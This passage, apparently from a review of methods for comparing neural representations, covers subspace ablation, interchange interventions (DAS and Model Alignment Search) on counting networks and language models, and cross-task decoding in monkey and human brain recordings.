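| Pythia 410M | Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Reordering | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | Invertible | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The syntax result is more surprising because sentences with the same template shared few words. Paraphrases often share words, so the meaning block may partly reflect shared vocabulary.

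Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate under ablation. But they tested these models only by retrieving nearest neighbours. They name as a next step removing the content block and checking whether a model can still recognise objects. The retrieval results show that a linear map can separate the two kinds of information, even in new examples, but not that the models use the two subspaces for different abilities.

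In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) removed syntax and meaning from the sentence vectors of the language model DeepSeek-V3. To estimate a sentence's syntax, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. To estimate its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. They then removed the part of the sentence's vector that lay along one of these averages. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same syntax, while removing syntax had a larger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. This result is closer to a one-way separation than to a double dissociation. They measured similarity between vectors and did not test what the model could still do after the removal.

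### Checking whether the map creates the separation

A flexible enough map might separate any two sets of labels, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, they generated 100 random maps for each learned one, with the same amounts of stretching but random orientations. They also trained new maps on shuffled answers. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the shuffled-answer maps. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios close to 1.

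Another control used images of handwritten digits, whose content determines which digit they show, so content and digit category cannot be independent. When the researchers tried to separate the two, both blocks retrieved content about equally well. The procedure therefore does not separate every pair of properties.

These controls make it unlikely that the double dissociations in the motion and colour networks are artefacts of flexibility. The controls are less informative about the size of the effect, because Saha and colleagues also used ablation results to choose the maps. While training maps on the 11-task networks, they repeatedly added up the selective drops and kept the map with the largest total. That total leaves out collateral damage, which may be why the invertible map scored slightly below the rotation in the softplus networks, even though its training started from that rotation.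 They calculated the final index on new trials, which limits the bias from this selection.

For the retrieval results, a higher score for the invertible map has another possible explanation. Unlike a rotation, an invertible map can shrink a distracting direction until it barely affects which neighbours are nearest. Content and style could then occupy perpendicular subspaces and still appear to require an invertible map. Ablation does not have this problem. If a matrix $D$ stretches or mixes coordinates only within blocks, then

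$$(DQ)^{-1}M_A(DQ)=Q^{-1}M_AQ,$$

because mapping back undoes whatever $D$ did. The advantage of the invertible map in the motion and colour networks must therefore come from the orientation of the subspaces. In the vision models it could come from stretching alone. Some of the learned vision maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

### Zero as a replacement value

Ablation can also impair a task by putting the network into a state it never normally enters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special status as a neutral value. If a coordinate normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 does more than remove information about where in that range it lies. One alternative is to replace the block with its average,

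$$h'=Q^{-1}\big(M_AQh+(I-M_A)Q\bar h\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the network's average state. In the example, this sets the coordinate to about 5. An average can be unnatural too. If a network stores an angle on a ring, for instance, the average lies at the centre of the ring. Another option is to copy the block from a different trial, which is closely related to exchanging the contents of a subspace.

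The choice of replacement value can affect the result, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Saha and colleagues report only ablations to zero. A double dissociation partly guards against this problem, because disrupting the whole network would impair both tasks. Zeroing the motion block left colour accuracy at 0.836, so most of the network's processing must have survived. But zeroing the block could still disrupt the motion decision specifically, for example by giving later steps a misleading value instead of no value. Repeating the ablations with averages and with blocks from other trials would show how much the index depends on using zero.

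### What a double dissociation implies

Damage to simulated networks can produce a double dissociation without separate modules, although neuropsychologists have traditionally taken a double dissociation as strong evidence for them. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network from Plaut (1995) that mapped written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, so neither set was a module for one kind.

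*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* raises a different objection, that damaging a network with a single mechanism produces varying results, a few of which will look selective by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the motion and colour results, because all ten networks had a much larger index than their random and shuffled controls. Plaut's objection is harder to exclude, because the small collateral drops are compatible with the two blocks being parts of one system that both functions use to different degrees.

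Selective failure also doesn't identify what the removed part does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* reports an experiment that removed transistors from a processor one at a time. Removing certain transistors stopped only one of the video games the processor could run, but those transistors performed simple operations, such as addition, that weren't specific to that game. The Anti block might similarly perform an operation that several tasks need but DM1 doesn't. The networks had learned 11 tasks, but the published ablations measure only the two in each pair. Measuring all 11 after each ablation would show whether a block serves only one task or performs a computation that several tasks share.

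## Exchanging the contents of a subspace between networks

Removing a subspace can show that an ability depends on it, but not what the subspace represents. If it represents a count, replacing a 2 with a 5 should make the network behave as if the count were 5 and change nothing else. The strongest test of partial similarity between two networks uses the same idea. A researcher copies the contents of a subspace and the value of the variable it represents from the first network into the second, then checks whether the second behaves as if the variable had that value.

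### Exchanging a count within one network

Researchers first used this test within single networks. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on a source input and a target input, replaces part of the target state with the same part of the source state, and lets the target run continue. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied this to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The study made matching swaps in a neural model and in a simple program for the same task, and counted a swap as successful if both then gave the same output.

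Early versions of the method swapped groups of whole units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation $Q$ and swaps some of the rotated coordinates:

$$h^{\text{new}}=Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h^{\text{target}}+D\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\big).$$

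$D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each coordinate to be copied and 0 for the rest. The formula is the same as the ablation formula from the previous section, except that it uses the source's values instead of zeros.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used DAS to study counting. Their networks receive between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token, then must produce the same number of response tokens, followed by an end token. A simple program for this task keeps one count, which goes up before the trigger and down after it, and a phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared.

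Suppose a two-unit network stores the count $c$ and the phase $p$ as $(0.8c-0.6p,\;0.6c+0.8p)$, where $p$ is 1 before the trigger and −1 after it. The target run has received three demonstrations and the trigger, and has produced one response, so two responses remain. The source run has received five demonstrations but not the trigger.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Count | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
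| Target | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −1 |
| Source | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Target with the source's count | 4.6 | 2.2 | 5 | −1 |
| Target with the source's unit 1 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.96 | −1.72 |
| Target with the source's unit 2 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.04 | 1.72 |

After the count is exchanged, the network should produce five more responses and stop. Copying either unit alone gives the wrong count and a phase value that never occurs in normal operation. Copying only unit 2 also reverses the sign of the phase, as if the trigger had not yet appeared.

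The right rotation $Q$ for a trained network is not known in advance, so gradient descent learns it while the network's weights stay fixed. The program gives the correct output after each exchange, and training adjusts $Q$ to make the network produce that output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of new exchanges that produce the predicted output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats it as a graded measure of how well a program describes a network. In the counting experiments, an exchange counts as correct only if every later token that the task determines is correct.

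Grant and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained with three kinds of demonstration token matched the one-count program better than a program with separate counts for demonstrations and responses. In a network with 20 units, the activations of two units closely followed the count, but copying both gave an accuracy of only 0.399. Copying a single direction found with a learned linear map gave 0.826 in a network of the same size. Exchanges worked less well for large counts and when the source and target counts were far apart, so the count behaves more like a position on a scale than an exact symbol.

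### Stitching one network to another

The states of two networks have different axes, so the researcher has to convert a state from one network before inserting it into the other. Model stitching does this with a map $T$ from the states of network 1 to those of network 2. The converted state $T(h_1)$ replaces network 2's own state, and network 2's remaining layers compute the output. Training adjusts $T$ until that output matches network 1's.

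A stitch can succeed even when the two networks work differently. Suppose network 1 stores only the number of responses still to come, while network 2 stores the number of demonstrations and the number of responses so far, and stops when these are equal. A stitch could convert a remaining count of 2 into the pair (2, 0), and network 2 would correctly produce two more responses. In its own runs, network 2 also reaches (3, 1) and (4, 2), which lead to the same behaviour. The stitch never has to produce these states, because it needs only one adequate state for each behaviour.

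A stitch can also read information that network 1 holds but doesn't use. If network 1 has an unused copy of the count, the stitch can pass that copy to network 2, and network 2 can still produce the right output. Copying in the other direction would expose the problem, because writing a new value into the unused copy would not change network 1's behaviour.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) cites two earlier findings that support the same point. Smith and others (2025) successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. Hernandez and others (2022) found that later layers could transfer behaviour no matter how far they were from the layer receiving their states.

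### Exchange in every direction

Model Alignment Search (MAS) combines stitching with DAS. Instead of converting one network's states directly into the other's, it learns a rotation for each network that places the shared variable in the same coordinates. If the columns of $Q_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace of network $i$, copying from network $j$ into network $i$ gives

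$$h_i^{\text{new}}=h_i^{\text{target}}+Q_i\big(Q_j^{\mathsf T}h_j^{\text{source}}-Q_i^{\mathsf T}h_i^{\text{target}}\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between the source's and target's values in the shared coordinates. $Q_i$ converts that difference into a change in network $i$'s activations. The two layers can have different widths, because only the subspaces need the same number of dimensions.

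For example, suppose the source is the two-unit network above with a count of 5, and the target is a three-unit network that stores its count along the vector (2, 1, 2)/3. If the target's count is 2, the exchange adds 3 times that vector, or (2, 1, 2), to the target's state and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

Training uses four kinds of exchange at once: from network 1 to network 2, from network 2 to network 1, within network 1, and within network 2. The same rotation therefore has to work for both reading and writing a variable. As in DAS, Grant measures success by whether the exchange causes the behaviour it should.

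Each rotation can include one overall scale factor, but it cannot change the relative spacing of values. If network 1 represented counts at even spacing and network 2 represented large counts closer together, no rotation would match them all. A constant offset between the two count scales can also make an exchange fail. MAS is stricter in this respect than CKA, which removes constant offsets by centring.

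MAS also needs fewer maps than stitching when there are many networks. Comparing every pair of ten networks in both directions takes 90 stitches but only ten rotations. If each subspace is a network's entire activation space, combining two of the rotations gives an ordinary stitch.

In networks trained on the counting task, DAS and MAS could transfer the behaviour with as few as four dimensions, while a stitch worked almost perfectly with two. Grant explains that a stitch replaces the whole target state, so it needs only one adequate state for each behaviour. An exchange leaves most of the target state in place, so any trace of the old count outside the subspace can conflict with the new one. This may be why the exchange needs more dimensions.

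### Four number tasks

Grant compared networks trained on four versions of the counting task. The table shows what each version requires after five demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstration tokens | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Object | Any mixture of three kinds | Five response tokens |
| Same-Object | One kind, also used for responses | Five more of the same token |
| Modulo | Any mixture of three kinds | One response token, the remainder after dividing by 4 |
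| Rounding | Any mixture of three kinds | Six response tokens, the nearest multiple of 3 |

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), and small two-layer transformers. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the state changes at each step. For each task variant, Grant trained two networks with different random seeds. Each network learned one task to an accuracy above 99.99%.

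Behaviour transferred successfully between two Multi-Object GRUs. Within the Multi-Object, Modulo and Rounding GRUs, DAS found subspaces that matched a single numeric variable. Exchanges between Multi-Object GRUs and GRUs trained on the other tasks showed that their numeric representations differed. Stitching gave higher scores for these pairs, which Grant attributes to the fact that stitching can use information that doesn't affect the source network's behaviour.

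An exchange can fail for different reasons. A Modulo network needs only the remainder, so it might not store the full count, or it might store the count in a form that a rotation cannot match. The Same-Object result is harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that a rotation could not reliably isolate the count even within one Same-Object GRU, so a failed exchange between a Same-Object GRU and another network is weak evidence that the two networks differ.

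A further experiment shows partial similarity more clearly. Grant trained GRUs on strings of additions and subtractions, which require the network to track both the running total and the number of operations left. Grant successfully exchanged the count from a Multi-Object GRU with the number of operations left, but exchanging it with the running total worked less well. Limiting the totals to between 1 and 10, the same range as the number of operations, improved the exchange with the running total a lot, but it still worked less well than the exchange with the number of operations.

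The same two kinds of network therefore match well in one numeric subspace and less well in another. The count and the number of operations left change by one at a time, while the running total can change by any amount. Grant suggests that the networks use different number codes for step-by-step counting and for arithmetic.

### Where exchange and correlational scores disagree

The exchange results sometimes differ from CKA and from RSA, which correlates two tables of distances. They differ, for example, on the embedding layer, which assigns a vector to each input token before the network combines tokens. MAS transferred behaviour well between the embeddings of two Multi-Object GRUs, but their RSA score was low. This was partly because Grant had correlated the ranks of the distances. Correlating the distances themselves brought the score close to its maximum.

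Exchanging embeddings worked well even between architectures, with accuracies above 0.99 for all exchanges among Multi-Object GRUs, LSTMs and transformers. Exchange with a Same-Object GRU reached 0.555, which is unsurprising because a Same-Object embedding cannot indicate whether a token is a demonstration or a response. Grant also tried a much larger model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. It performed the counting task with the words "nut" and "seed" as its tokens, and exchange with a Multi-Object GRU reached 0.400.

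In the later layers of the transformers, the disagreement was reversed. CKA and RSA indicated some similarity between two Multi-Object transformers, but exchanging their hidden states rarely transferred the count. Grant and colleagues had found that these small transformers recalculate the count from all the earlier tokens at every step, so changing one hidden state has little effect on what comes next.

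The low exchange score means that the latest state alone does not carry the count forward. The two transformers may still count in the same way, since both may recalculate the count in the same way. Grant therefore also describes a stepwise version of MAS, which exchanges the subspace at every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point. For a transformer, the choice of positions matters as much as the choice of subspace.

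### Toxic and non-toxic language models

Grant also used stepwise MAS on copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Some received further training on toxic text and others on non-toxic text, from three public collections. The broad "toxic" category covered comments with any toxicity label, attempts to bypass a chatbot's restrictions, and the less preferred of two chatbot replies.

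Each model then continued 1,000 short passages by 64 tokens. For every pair of models, Grant exchanged states partway through these continuations and trained the rotations so that the target model would predict what the source model had generated. Grant reports that the method revealed the difference between the toxic and non-toxic models.

This experiment extends the method beyond toy tasks, but it compares something broader than a toxicity subspace. The rotations had to transfer whatever helped predict the source model's words, including vocabulary and topic. The target model also received the source model's text after the exchange, so it could make some correct predictions from that text alone. To show that two models encode toxicity itself in the same way, an exchange would have to change the output's toxicity without changing its topic.

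### Exchanges that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an exchange can have the predicted effect even if the network does not normally use the subspace. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is 1 when some feature is present and 0 otherwise, but nothing downstream uses it. Unit 2 is always 0, but if it were active, the output would rise by 10 times its activation. This layer plays no part in how the network uses the feature.

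Suppose we now exchange the contents of the line along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Copying from the state (1, 0), where the feature is present, into the state (0, 0), where it is absent, gives (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises by 5. The exchange takes the feature's value from unit 1 and puts half of it into unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call unit 1's direction causally disconnected and unit 2's direction dormant. A search that rewards changes in the output will readily find the line between these two directions.

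Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this problem in a language model that had to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Using DAS, they found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Further experiments on the model's mechanism supported that direction. They argue that exchanges in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. This is somewhat reassuring for the transformer comparisons above, which used the residual stream.

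In the two-unit layer, copying along (1, 1) raises the output by 5, and copying along the perpendicular direction (1, −1) lowers it by 5. The layer can therefore also be described as carrying the feature in both directions, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equivalent but consider it implausible for real models. Their results suggest that such pairs of directions exist in every layer of a certain type that lies between two components sharing the feature, and they doubt that a model would have so many genuine codes that cancel out.

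Zhengxuan Wu and others disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in 2024, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note. Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a test that does not depend on settling the dispute. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and target states, $P$ the projection onto the learned subspace, and $w$ the sensitivity of the output to each activation. To a first approximation,

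$$w^{\mathsf T}\Delta=w^{\mathsf T}P\Delta+w^{\mathsf T}(I-P)\Delta.$$

The effect of copying the whole state is the sum of the effects of copying its perpendicular parts. In the two-unit layer, these effects are 5 and −5, which sum to 0. Copying a subspace can have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if copying the rest of the state changes the output in the opposite direction. Copying the whole state involves no learning, so it provides a reference for what the network itself produces.

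Copying a learned subspace often has a larger effect than copying the whole state. When the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, copying one learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

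MAS also learns its subspaces from their effects on the output, so it could find such directions too. Exchanging values both ways does not rule them out, because the position along (1, 1) varies with the feature, so a value can be copied from that line as well as into it. Copying a whole state between networks requires a learned map, so it cannot serve as an untrained reference. A researcher can still copy whole states within each network and check whether the learned subspace has a larger effect than the whole state. The check should measure how far the output moves, because a count of correct outputs may hide the difference.

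### States that the network never reaches by itself

The state (0.5, 0.5) in this example never occurs in normal operation, because unit 2 is always 0. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and others showed in 2026 that interventions can push a network's states outside their usual distribution and activate hidden pathways. The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

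Exchanging the contents of a subspace has an advantage over setting them to zero, because the copied values come from a real run. But combining them with the rest of the target state may still produce a state that the network never encountered in training. In the Modulo task, for example, the number of demonstrations can reach 20 before the trigger, but the number of remaining responses never exceeds 3 after it. Copying a count of 15 into a state from after the trigger could therefore fail because the combination is unfamiliar, even if the two networks had the same code for numbers.

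One safeguard is to choose exchanges that should produce a state resembling a natural one. In the first counting example, the altered state has a count of 5 after the trigger. The network also reaches that combination without an exchange, so a researcher can compare the altered state with natural states that have the same count and phase. If they are far apart, the exchange has also changed something else.

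### Different programs that pass the same test

DAS starts with a program and then searches for subspaces that fit it, an order that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Even when a program fits well, a different one may fit equally well. Grant and colleagues found this in the Same-Object GRUs. With rotations, accuracy was relatively low for both the one-count and two-count programs. When they allowed any invertible linear map plus a constant, instead of only rotations, accuracy rose above 95% for both.

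The two-count network described earlier passes the test for a single count although it stores two. Suppose it has received three demonstrations and produced one response, so its state is (3, 1). A linear map can convert this state to the difference between the counts and the number of responses, which gives (2, 1). Replacing the difference with 5 and mapping back gives (6, 1), and the network produces five more responses.

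A rotation would leave the sum of the two counts unchanged, because the sum is perpendicular to the difference. The new state would then be (4.5, −0.5), which again has a difference of 5. But no natural run contains half a demonstration or a negative number of responses, so the network may not respond correctly. Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes it harder for the wrong program to pass. It can also make the right program fail, since the motion and colour networks of the previous section had separable subspaces that no rotation could isolate.

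Even a general linear map does not make every program fit, and for another program its accuracy was only 72.2% in the Multi-Object GRUs and 89.4% in the Same-Object GRUs. Some of the accuracy may also come from the map itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 study by Sutter and others in which a linear map sometimes gave a higher exchange accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and others suggest that the map may "learn the task". Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much accuracy the map can achieve without anything the network has learned.

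A perfect score can also leave it unclear what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. One subspace seemed to represent the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", and every exchange produced the expected output. Closer analysis showed that the subspace represented the two words separately instead of the relation between them. Another network compared two pairs of items by whether the items in each pair were equal. Its score was also perfect, but its subspaces represented the equality of each pair and could not be split into representations of the items.

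Whether a network stores the number of remaining responses directly or derives it from two other counts matters less when comparing networks than when explaining one. If maps between two networks can transfer this number in both directions, the networks' codes for it are interchangeable in either case. This conclusion is weaker if the maps are flexible enough to compute the number themselves, so exchange accuracy means little without a description of the maps allowed.

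### When one network can only be recorded

All of these exchanges require writing into both networks. Researchers can often record a brain's activity but not change it. Grant simulated this situation by treating one of two Multi-Object GRUs as inaccessible. During training, its states could serve as sources, but nothing could be written into it. Grant added a training term, the counterfactual latent objective, to compensate for the missing exchanges.

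Afterwards, Grant tested exchanges into the supposedly inaccessible network. The new method came closer to the accuracy of full MAS than a rotation trained only to match the two networks' states. A stitch trained only on the accessible network's behaviour served as the lower bound. This test was possible because the inaccessible network was a simulation. With a real brain, recordings could help find a candidate subspace, but confirming that its contents affect behaviour would still require stimulation.

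## Shared and separate subspaces in brain recordings

Most evidence about shared subspaces in the brain comes from recordings, where each neuron's firing rate takes the place of a unit's activation. If the same electrodes record while an animal performs several tasks, researchers can compare directions as they would within one artificial network.

### Testing a decoder on a second task

A decoder is a classifier trained on recorded activity, like the probes used on language models. A linear decoder calculates

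$$f(x)=w^{\mathsf T}x+b$$

from the firing rates $x$ and chooses one of two categories according to the sign of the result. In cross-task decoding, researchers train the decoder on one task and apply it, unchanged, to another. If the brain encodes colour along perpendicular directions in the two tasks, the decoder can only guess in the second.

Suppose two neurons respond to red with (1, 0) and to green with (−1, 0) in the first task, so the decoder learns to use only the first neuron. In the second task, red gives (1, 3) and green gives (−1, −3). The decoder is still right every time, although the lines from green to red in the two tasks are 72° apart. Successful transfer therefore shows that the colour codes agree along the decoder's direction, but they may differ along others. If red and green had swapped places in the second task, the decoder would always be wrong, so accuracy well below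 chance also indicates a shared direction.

A shift in activity between tasks can hide a shared direction. If the second task raised the first neuron's activity by 5, the decoder would label everything red, and its accuracy would be 50%. Centring each task's activity separately prevents this.

### Three tasks with common parts

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys to judge objects that varied in colour from red to green and in shape from a "bunny" to a "tee". The monkeys answered by looking at one of four targets. In the task names, the letter stands for the feature and the number for the pair of targets:

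| Task | Feature | Correct eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Green: lower left. Red: upper right |

C1 thus combines the colour judgement of C2 with the responses of S1. The monkeys did one task per block of trials, and the task changed once their accuracy reached about 70%. A signal marked the change, but the monkeys had to work out the new task from their rewards.

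The researchers recorded from five brain regions over 34 sessions. To train decoders, they combined neurons from different sessions into one artificial population by matching trials with similar stimuli and outcomes. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for cognitive control, a colour decoder trained on C2 also worked on C1, and the reverse. Response decoders transferred between S1 and C1 in the same way. The other regions shared the response code more than the colour code:

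| Region | Neurons | Colour transfer, C1 and C2 | Response transfer, S1 and C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | 480 | Yes | Yes |
| Frontal eye fields | 149 | Weaker and later | Yes |
| Parietal cortex | 64 | Weaker and later | Yes |
| Anterior inferior temporal cortex | 239 | Weaker and later | Yes |
| Striatum | 149 | Not significant | Yes |

Tafazoli and colleagues conclude that the regions outside the prefrontal cortex represent colour in subspaces more specific to each task. But the colour decoders had 403 usable neurons in the prefrontal cortex, 110 in the striatum and 54 in the parietal cortex, and a decoder with fewer neurons is more likely to miss a weak shared code. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of neurons from every region would make the comparison fairer.

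Movement could also explain the colour result. C1 and C2 require different eye movements, but in both tasks red calls for a movement to the right and green for one to the left, so a decoder that had learned to distinguish right from left would also transfer between them. Several results count against this explanation. Response decoders transferred only weakly between the two pairs of targets. Prefrontal colour decoders began to transfer 65 to 84 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and response decoders only at 128 milliseconds. (Each time marks the start of a 100-millisecond window, so the order is more informative than the exact values.) When the researchers included errors so that each colour occurred equally often with each response, they often found similar results, though from many fewer trials.

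Both monkeys had trained for years, which might have shaped how their brains divided the tasks. The review *Cognitive Control* describes brain-imaging experiments in which people, without such practice, followed new combinations of known rules correctly on the first attempt. Classifiers trained on activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex recognised the parts of a task in both familiar and new combinations.

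### Strengthening one subspace and suppressing another

If tasks share subspaces, the brain needs a way to select the right ones for the current task. Tafazoli and colleagues examined this at the start of C1 blocks, when the monkeys were still working out which task they were in. The targets in use always changed between blocks, so the monkeys quickly recognised C2. But after C2, the next task could be either S1 or C1, and the monkeys needed many trials to tell which.

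To estimate which task the monkeys expected, the researchers trained a decoder to distinguish S1 from C1 using prefrontal activity recorded before the stimulus appeared. They call its output the monkey's belief about the task. The activity that distinguished the two tasks also persisted through the intervening C2 block, where the decoder identified the earlier task 62% of the time.

The next table covers C1 blocks in which the monkeys had last used these targets for S1 and performed poorly at first. Chance is 50% in every row:

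| What the decoder identifies | Accuracy, trials 1–40 | Accuracy, trials 71–110 |
|---|---|---|
| Current task (C1 rather than S1) | 42% | 54% |
| Colour, trained on C2 | 64% | 69% |
| Shape, trained on S1 | 53% | 49% |

As the monkeys discovered that colour mattered, the shared colour code became stronger and the shape code faded. The response code did not change significantly, which makes sense because S1 and C1 use the same targets. When the previous task with these targets had also been C1, the task decoder was already 67% accurate in the first 40 trials, and colour decoding barely changed, going from 63% to 62%.

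Tafazoli and colleagues measure the change with a compression index, the logarithm of the ratio of the distance between red and green along the colour direction to the distance between bunny and tee along the shape direction. The index was higher in the colour tasks than in the shape task and rose as the monkeys discovered C1. Neurons that preferred the unused pair of targets also fired less, and the monkeys' prefrontal activity adjusted in this way within three to six trials. A task can therefore change the scale of a code without changing its direction. Under a whole-space score, such a change would count as a difference between representations, as in the earlier example with the stretched context unit. But a decoder trained in another task can still work, because the direction is shared.

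The belief signal was stronger when colour decoding was better and shape decoding worse. This fits the proposal that belief about the task selects the subspaces, but the changes were small and the evidence is correlational. The researchers compared averages over overlapping windows of 40 trials, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a block will correlate. A stronger test would measure whether belief on a single trial predicts the colour code on that trial, after removing the average trend across the block.

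The study also compared the colour and response signals trial by trial. In C1, a stronger signal in the shared colour subspace predicted a stronger signal in the shared response subspace slightly later. It did not predict a stronger response signal for the C2 targets before the eye movement began. In C2, the colour signal predicted a response towards the C2 targets instead. We would expect this order and dependence on the task if the brain converts the colour code into a response. But the C1 analysis used only 63 neurons from one monkey, and a third signal, such as attention, could strengthen both codes. Showing that the brain uses the colour subspace would require changing the activity there and observing a different eye movement.

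### Self and others in the human hippocampus

Two codes can also have the same internal arrangement without sharing any directions. Suppose four neurons represent your position on a screen, $(x,y)$, as $(x,y,0,0)$, and another person's position as $(0,0,x,y)$. The two subspaces are perpendicular, so a decoder for your position gives no information about the other person's. But the distances between positions are the same in both codes, and moving the first two values into the last two places translates one code into the other.

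*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* looks for such an arrangement in 726 neurons from 21 patients with epilepsy. The patients used a joystick to move a circle around a screen and catch fleeing squares, called prey. Many trials had two prey, so the researchers distinguished the chosen prey, which the patient eventually caught, from the unchosen one. For five patients, some trials also included a predator.

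About 30% of the neurons tracked the patient's own circle, 26% the chosen prey and 19% the unchosen prey, and these groups overlapped considerably. The researchers divided the screen into 36 squares and mapped each neuron's average firing rate for every square the patient's circle occupied. They mapped the prey and the predator in the same way. The ten largest principal components of the maps for the patient's circle explained 71% of the variance in those maps but only 12% in the chosen-prey maps.

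They then compared the maps in three ways. The alignment index measures how much variance the subspaces share. For the next comparison, they found perpendicular four-dimensional subspaces for each pair and used a linear map to predict positions in one from positions in the other. Finally, they trained a decoder to tell left from right for one object and tested it on another:

| Pair | Alignment index | Linear prediction (held-out $R^2$) | Left–right transfer |
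|---|---|---|---|
| Self and chosen prey | 0.15 | 0.29 | 73% |
| Self and unchosen prey | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32% |
| Self and predator | 0.17 | 0.28 | Too little data |
| Chosen and unchosen prey | 0.13 | 0.85 | 26% |

The codes for the two prey are the clearest example of related codes in different subspaces. Their alignment index is low, but a linear map predicts most of one code from the other. The two arrangements may still differ in shape, because a linear map can stretch them. Allowing only rotations and uniform rescaling would test whether the shapes match. Predictions between the codes for self and others are much weaker, so those codes are only partly related.

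A left–right decoder can transfer between nearly perpendicular subspaces. For example, if two ten-dimensional codes vary equally in every direction, and share one direction while the other nine are perpendicular, their alignment index is only 0.1, but a decoder that uses the shared direction would still transfer perfectly. The values of 32% and 26% are below chance, which suggests that the code for left and right is reversed for the unchosen prey.

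### Noise and chasing as alternative explanations

A low alignment index can also result from noisy measurements. In a check on the hippocampal recordings, the researchers split the trials in half, estimated the self maps from each half and compared the patterns of covariance among neurons. The self maps from the two halves were no more alike than the self and chosen-prey maps were. This comparison is not quite fair because the self and prey maps came from the same trials and could share noise, but it shows that much of the apparent difference between the codes could be measurement error.

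Comparing the index with random subspaces does not solve this problem. The real subspaces overlapped less than random ones drawn from the combined data, but pure noise would probably give the same result. Ten directions from one set of maps would capture only about 1.4% (10/726) of the variance in an unrelated set from 726 neurons. Maps with 36 positions span at most 35 dimensions after centring, so two sets span at most 70, and ten random directions within those 70 would capture about 14% (10/70) of the variance. Unrelated noise would therefore appear significantly more perpendicular than chance. The alignment index between two halves of the self data would be a better reference, because it would show how low the index falls when the code is the same.

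The patients' behaviour also makes the results harder to interpret. Someone who chases a prey to the left side of the screen soon has their own circle on the left as well. A neuron that tracks only the circle will then also seem to prefer the left for the chosen prey, and a decoder trained on the circle's position will transfer to the prey's. The researchers separated these influences when they counted which neurons tracked which object, but not in the subspace analysis, where they built the maps from simple averages. Similarly, if the two prey tended to be on opposite sides, this might produce the reversed code. Testing the decoder only when the circle and the prey were on opposite sides would help distinguish a shared code from a shared location.

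Gaze raises the same problem, because patients usually looked at their own circle or the prey they were chasing. A decoder trained on gaze position identified the side of the patient's circle 79% of the time. In the four patients with enough eye-tracking data, adding gaze to the single-neuron model hardly changed its accuracy. The study presents this as evidence that gaze has a separate influence, but the result does not remove the correlation between gaze and position from the maps used for decoding.

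### Motor cortex across several movements

Subspaces overlap much more in the motor cortex, at least for related hand movements. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings from three monkeys. In some sessions, the monkeys did wrist tasks, where they pushed against a fixed handle, moved freely or moved against an elastic load. In others, they gripped a tube or picked up and dropped a ball. Each session yielded 45 to 91 recording units, and the researchers used 12 principal components to describe the activity in each task.

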